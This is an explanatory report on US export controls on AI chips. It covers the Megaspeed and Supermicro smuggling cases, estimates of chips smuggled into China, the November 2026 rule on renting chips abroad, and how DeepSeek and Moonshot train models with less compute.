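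Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations of the company and six other people continue. Malaysian police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but their minister would not say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in late November 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*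 (2026).

Prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case on 8 December 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of the customers was a conglomerate with military ties, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports, citing the Justice Department's press release, that Shao is a fugitive and that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

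The new indictment also describes how the alleged conspirators got around a refusal to sell. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The hold, like the Entity List, identified buyers by name, so an order placed through another company could avoid it.

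Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful". It has opened an internal inquiry into its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips.

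### Nvidia's position before the Senate

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

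His prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. He had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised to investigate and cooperate with the government. Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and he said he never gave her confidential information.

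The wording closely follows the "knowledge" test in the export rules and leaves open where the chips went. Huang also said Nvidia could hardly control leaks from its "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). That describes the Supermicro route fairly well, but it fits Megaspeed less well because press reports name Nvidia itself as one of Megaspeed's direct suppliers.

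Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify chip sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In the December charges, prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the alleged scheme, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

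### Estimating the smuggling that nobody has found

Epoch AI's estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The second number is larger because many of the chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e, Megaspeed for 111,000, and the other ten cases together for about a tenth of the total.

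Epoch AI then makes two adjustments in opposite directions. It reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro it assumes that somewhere between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers got there, and for Megaspeed anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. A further discount assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. It then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected, because most smuggling probably never becomes public:

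smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is real ÷ share detected

Nobody knows how much chip smuggling authorities detect, but Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%. This is based partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can often trace earlier shipments through records.

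Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing values at random from each range. A simpler version uses the midpoint of each range and reduces the alleged 282,000 H100e to about 150,000. The table shows how much the final estimate then depends on detection.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
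| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

The last column is close to the result of Epoch AI's full simulation for this method, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI puts the top of its detection range at 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. At 60%, the discounted total would be 250,000.)

Assuming the same detection rate for every case is questionable, because a scheme with 10,000 servers is surely easier to find than an order for a few hundred chips. If investigators had found all the schemes as large as Supermicro's but only a tenth of the smaller ones, the discounted total would be about 350,000. But governments may also have large investigations that they haven't announced.

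The second method starts from the number of sellers inside China. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for that year, with 204 to 12,000 chips each. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to about 145,000.

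For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers and allows for much larger sellers during the months when Washington blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers got more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July, almost $400 million from a single seller. For the two years combined, the resale method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

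Epoch AI's headline estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, is a weighted average of the two methods. Averaging also narrows the interval, which makes sense if the methods' errors are independent. They are only partly independent, because five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may have come through Company-1. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

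### Three other ways to estimate the total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled both small shell companies that buy from resellers and cloud companies that buy directly from server makers and send some of the chips on. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same chips.

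| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Total for 2024 and 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 663,000 |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, built its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from CNAS.

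Trade statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on indictments or brokers. China's customs office records where imports were made, while Taiwan's records where exports are shipped. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

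That ratio alone proves little, since the customs category includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely. The price is better evidence, because servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about what an AI server costs. The average also rose sharply in 2026. Legal RTX graphics cards would not explain these prices, because eight of them cost less than $100,000 at list price. But customs data don't show which chips the servers contain, and some of the "units" could be whole racks of ordinary servers.

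Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e, compared with Huawei's entire output of 880,000 H100e for the year.

SemiAnalysis's largest figure is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1 million H100s. A B200 uses about 2,000 watts, so the same power would run 750,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100e. Both results are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, but SemiAnalysis published its figure in late 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Adding the 550,000 H100e from the trade data to Epoch AI's median gives 1.2 million, so the estimates may be compatible.

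Outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure, because SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources and sells the detailed data to subscribers. It believes the largest source of smuggled chips is re-exports from the United States, which the Malaysian statistics would miss.

### More inspectors

Inspections are the simplest remedy, but BIS has had little money for them. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS expects extra enforcement to pay for itself, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to fines of more than $200 million.

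Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. More staff could speed up such cases and might find more of them. But more inspectors would not have helped much in the Supermicro case if they had announced their visits and only counted boxes. Inspectors also need foreign governments to cooperate, as in the Megaspeed inspection, which BIS agents carried out with Singaporean officials.

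CNAS also recommends rewarding whistleblowers. This seems well suited to chip smuggling, because a scheme like the one in the Supermicro indictment needs executives, brokers, warehouse workers and shippers, and any of them could report it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Singapore, and its owner could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

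The location check can wrongly flag an honest customer if a slow network makes the chip look too far away. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the check from another place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat a missing response as a warning sign. But dummy servers would fail at once because they have no key. CNAS suggests that BIS require regular location proofs as a condition of export licences.

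The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some means of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as location signals, inspections or statements from the companies. Congress is considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text is expected in December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

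The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

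Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose just one of the methods. If it chose inspections, they would have to be "periodic" but not necessarily random, so a smuggler could again prepare a warehouse for them. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

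Nvidia has already deployed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect and prevent smuggling. In his statement, he didn't explain how it works or whether customers have to use it. If they can switch it off, it will mostly confirm the location of chips that haven't been smuggled. Huang also announced a chief compliance officer, a head of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls, but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

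Even a perfect location check would not flag a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet. American law generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

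## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips that US law barred it from buying, provided the chips stayed in someone else's data centre outside China. By one estimate, Chinese companies are renting about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) abroad in 2026, more than Huawei will make all year. A new rule requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100e. It is an interim final rule, so it has applied since 19 November while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027.

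### Why renting was legal

Export law mostly covers things that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, it sends its program and training data to the data centre and gets the trained weights back, but the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator still owns them. Before large language models existed, BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

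Renting chips abroad has few technical drawbacks. A training run lasts weeks, and the chips' constant exchange of intermediate results happens inside the data centre, so it hardly matters that a signal from Malaysia takes a few hundredths of a second to reach China. Renters also avoid the high prices that smugglers charge.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeats the estimate of 1 million H100e from the South China Morning Post and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rented total is not exactly comparable with Huawei's 880,000 for 2026, because it may include capacity that companies leased in earlier years.

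Rental contracts are private, so estimates of the total rely on assumptions about how much of a data centre its Chinese tenants use. A rough cost check suggests the figure is at least possible. If all the rented chips were B200s, 1 million H100e would be 400,000 chips, or 50,000 servers. At $400,000 each, the servers would cost $20 billion. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The forecast for 2027 was made in October 2026, before the new rule, so it is probably too high now.

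### The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2026 guidance

The Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers.

| Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No cap on chips for companies based there |
| Most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil | A cap for each country of 790 million TPP up to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, with extra room for approved companies |
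| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Buyers in the middle tier could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward their country's cap. The rule set separate limits for the most trusted cloud companies. Those based in allied countries could each place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside top-tier countries, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces American trade rules.

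These caps would have limited Chinese rentals indirectly, since a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. But they would also have limited users with no connection to China, such as a Brazilian hospital or an Indian university. Companies and allied governments protested. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* noted that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

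The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says this left doubt about which parts still applied, because some had restated older BIS guidance. In May 2026 BIS issued new guidance on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, which need a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they are. China's Commerce Ministry was probably responding to that guidance in early June when, asked about American efforts to close "regulatory loopholes", it accused Washington of abusing export controls (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

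The guidance applied to buyers, so it didn't restrict renting. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia that couldn't get a licence to buy chips could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

### What the November rule requires

The 2009 opinion was an obstacle to a direct ban on renting, so BIS controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully abandoning it.

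Under the export rules, a company's "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Data-centre operators are best placed to do this because they sign the rental contracts, while Nvidia may be two or three sales removed from the tenant.

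The obligation also stays with the chips. If a data centre in Thailand opens with only Thai customers and later rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the exporter. Foreign goods with only a small share of American parts normally fall outside US jurisdiction, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exception doesn't apply here.

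BIS will review rental applications case by case, but a Chinese subsidiary that applies to buy the same chips abroad faces a presumption of denial. The stricter treatment of purchases makes some sense, since a government can end a rental later but can't easily get back a chip it has let someone buy.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns the operator's future chip orders, probably because BIS has less legal authority over chips that are already installed and whose use hasn't changed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese tenants contestable, so operators can't be sure that their past rentals are legally safe.

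The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS says they don't pose the same threat. The exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies, but it's hard to police because the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model. An operator would have to know what its tenant was running, and most cloud companies promise their customers not to look.

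A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, but the new rule sets no national caps. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They are not exempt from the rental limit, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

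BIS also tightened its rules for chip designers that are based in the countries that now need licences or have parent companies there. It presumes that any advanced processor they order from a foundry is a restricted AI chip, and it has made that presumption harder to overcome.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000, so 214 chips are enough, which is just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

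DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster came to about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. A developer just below the limit could still have done the same training, but a two-month run would have taken more than five months.

The limit would therefore slow the training of a model like V3 but not prevent it. At peak 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about 11 weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% of peak, which is more realistic, they would take a little over six months. A company that wants to compete with the leading American laboratories needs far more chips. xAI's Colossus drew 300 megawatts in early 2025, enough to run about 200,000 H100s, which is more than 260 times the limit.

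It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. Wiley Rein describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Suppose a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups. If BIS adds them together, the site has 1,000 chips that count and needs a licence, but if it counts each tenant separately, each is well below the limit. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how BIS adds up use to be a main subject of public comments.

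BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" to stop operators from avoiding the limit by dividing a large cluster among several small buildings. Linked data centres are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for their Chinese customers separate from the rest.

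### Halted shipments and suspended loans

Chinese companies expected restrictions. Three unnamed people told Reuters that some firms had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity abroad and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). That story appeared on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule. Any company that signed a contract in those four days gained little, because existing services also need a licence by February.

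Suppliers reacted more strongly than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, according to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues. Sources told the Financial Times that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply (TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026)). A pause of a few weeks is understandable when a mistake could lead to prosecution, particularly after the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed scandal.

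Some of the damage could outlast the pause. Banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Data centres typically borrow against future rent, so lenders have good reason to stop paying out if they doubt that the main tenant can stay. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that works on data centres, fell as much as 19% on 17 November (EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026)).

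### Beijing and Kuala Lumpur respond

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning that the United States was applying its own law to dealings between other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The second description is accurate, since the rule can require a Malaysian company to get US permission before renting chips to a Chinese customer. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry didn't name any, but China's suspended rare-earth controls are due to return in January 2027 and would be an easy choice.

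Malaysia's government has been more accommodating. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply and said the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

By December he was asking the United States which companies import Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia, because his officials lacked proper records. "How do they expect us to enforce", he asked parliament, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported. His complaint is fair because Nvidia and the server makers know much more about who has the chips than the Malaysian government does. The new licence applications will give BIS the same information.

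Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule concerns chips shipped there. Still, his remarks show that the government wants American investment, including a $15 billion Google project, without having to turn away Chinese money.

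### Will it work?

The simplest way round the limit is to rent from several unrelated operators. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of three operators would have more computing power than DeepSeek used for V3. The operators might not know about one another. BIS's provision on linked data centres would cover this only if the sites worked as a single whole.

Splitting a cluster across sites slows training, because the chips have to exchange results over much slower connections. It hardly affects running a finished model, since each user's question can go to whichever site is free. BIS says it wants to restrict both, but the limit on a single site should work much better for restricting training.

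Enforcement is harder, because renting computing power involves no shipment to inspect. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller in a third country, or through a start-up whose owners are difficult to trace. The BIS rule covers indirect as well as direct access and makes the companies that sign the contracts responsible for checking. BIS also warns that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Those threats give Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate, but they don't help its officials find out who is behind a rental contract.

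BIS also has to enforce a rule it didn't write. Its press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Members of Congress were already attacking the bureau over its H200 approvals. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics.

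American companies lose some business too. Nvidia sells fewer chips to operators that depended on Chinese tenants, and American cloud companies have to turn some customers away or apply for licences. BIS has responded by exempting American-owned companies from the licences for the five countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. Nvidia's losses are probably small for now, because its customers were competing for scarce chips throughout 2026 and it should be able to sell a server that can't go to Malaysia to another buyer. The operators and banks that financed buildings for Chinese tenants have more to lose.

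Opponents of chip controls also argue that the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei. That is likely in the long run, but Huawei already can't meet demand, and its entire 2026 output would not replace the computing power that Chinese companies are estimated to rent. The rule could strengthen Huawei more after 2027 if Chinese memory makers expand as planned. The recommender exemption somewhat reduces the pressure to switch to Huawei, since it lets shops and video apps keep using American chips for part of their work.

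### The Remote Access Security Act

One large gap remains inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The November rule doesn't apply to such a data centre, because it covers only chips that leave the country or change hands outside it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for a rental even if the chip never moved, whether it was in Texas or had been in Malaysia for years. It would no longer have to work around its opinions of 2009 and 2014.

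Reuters' sources said Chinese companies feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would help the bill pass. The bill was still not law in early December. Even if it passes, it will only give BIS the power to control rentals. Officials will then have to decide which rentals need a licence and find out who is renting the chips.

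## DeepSeek and Moonshot: Chinese models built with less compute

Chinese companies have access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), about a seventh of the world's AI compute. They rent more than a third of their share from foreign data centres. On most of the recent tests, their best models match American models released four to eight months earlier. The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, perhaps by a few months, but that figure is very uncertain because nobody can observe how they would have progressed without the controls.

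DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. R1's low cost alarmed investors, temporarily wiping over a trillion dollars off American technology shares, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, in October.

### China's share of the world's compute

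ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented before H200 sales began.

| Source of compute | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
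| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made total, and chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and others make up the rest. The estimate of remote use is the least reliable because it combines known projects, such as a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance, with an allowance for undiscovered ones.

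ChinaTalk also published a check from the other direction, which starts from the work that China's chips do. It estimates that answering users, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and similar jobs keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so the jobs need 431,000. Training needs another 128,000. Finally, the calculation assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use, since some are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs:

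(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end, but the close match is partly luck. The last step uses 20%, but anything from 10% (a total of 5.6 million chips) to 30% (1.9 million) is plausible. The calculation also seems to adjust for idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but applies it to a number that already includes idle chips. There are only about 271,000 running chips, with training averaged over the year, which would imply a total of 1.4 million. The supply-side count is therefore the better guide.

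Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China's 2.8 million is 14% of a world total of about 20 million, so these five companies had around five times as much as all of China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the same ratio between the United States and China, and cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in large clusters of fast chips could be tenfold. The totals for the five companies and China overlap slightly, because American cloud companies own some of the chips that Chinese customers rent. Without the rented chips, China's share falls to 9%, close to the 10% in Epoch AI's database.

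These totals include far more than the compute used to train leading models. Epoch AI found that even in the United States, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top developers.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot save compute

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights take part in processing any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, two to calculate the model's guess and four to work out the adjustments. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

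6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic.

Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips have to exchange a lot of data over the H800's slow links. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote software that keeps the chips calculating while data is in transit. They also did most of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

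R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, by a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one by a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is right. The training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely:

advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

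If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. GRPO saves memory and computation because it doesn't use a "critic", the second large model that older methods trained to predict how well an answer would score.

Moonshot saved compute on its earlier K2 model by using a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on each batch of training data. Its researchers had found that this optimiser, Muon, needs about half the training compute of the standard one for the same result. Kimi K3 is another mixture-of-experts model, with 2.8 trillion weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company kept K3 as the base for K3.1 Pro and used much more compute on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error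 training used for R1, across hundreds of types of task. This let it release a better model three months later without repeating the most compute-intensive stage of training.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute went into several models and scores their abilities on an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
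| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 141 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The row for gpt-oss-120b is the most informative, because OpenAI had plenty of chips and still built a model about as good as R1 with about the same compute. Chinese developers are very efficient, but the table doesn't support the idea that they learned something from scarcity that their American competitors don't know.

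DeepSeek's models are also cheap to use. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### What the reported costs leave out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This widely quoted figure covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the cluster, whose 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, which excludes the cost of training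 the model it started from.

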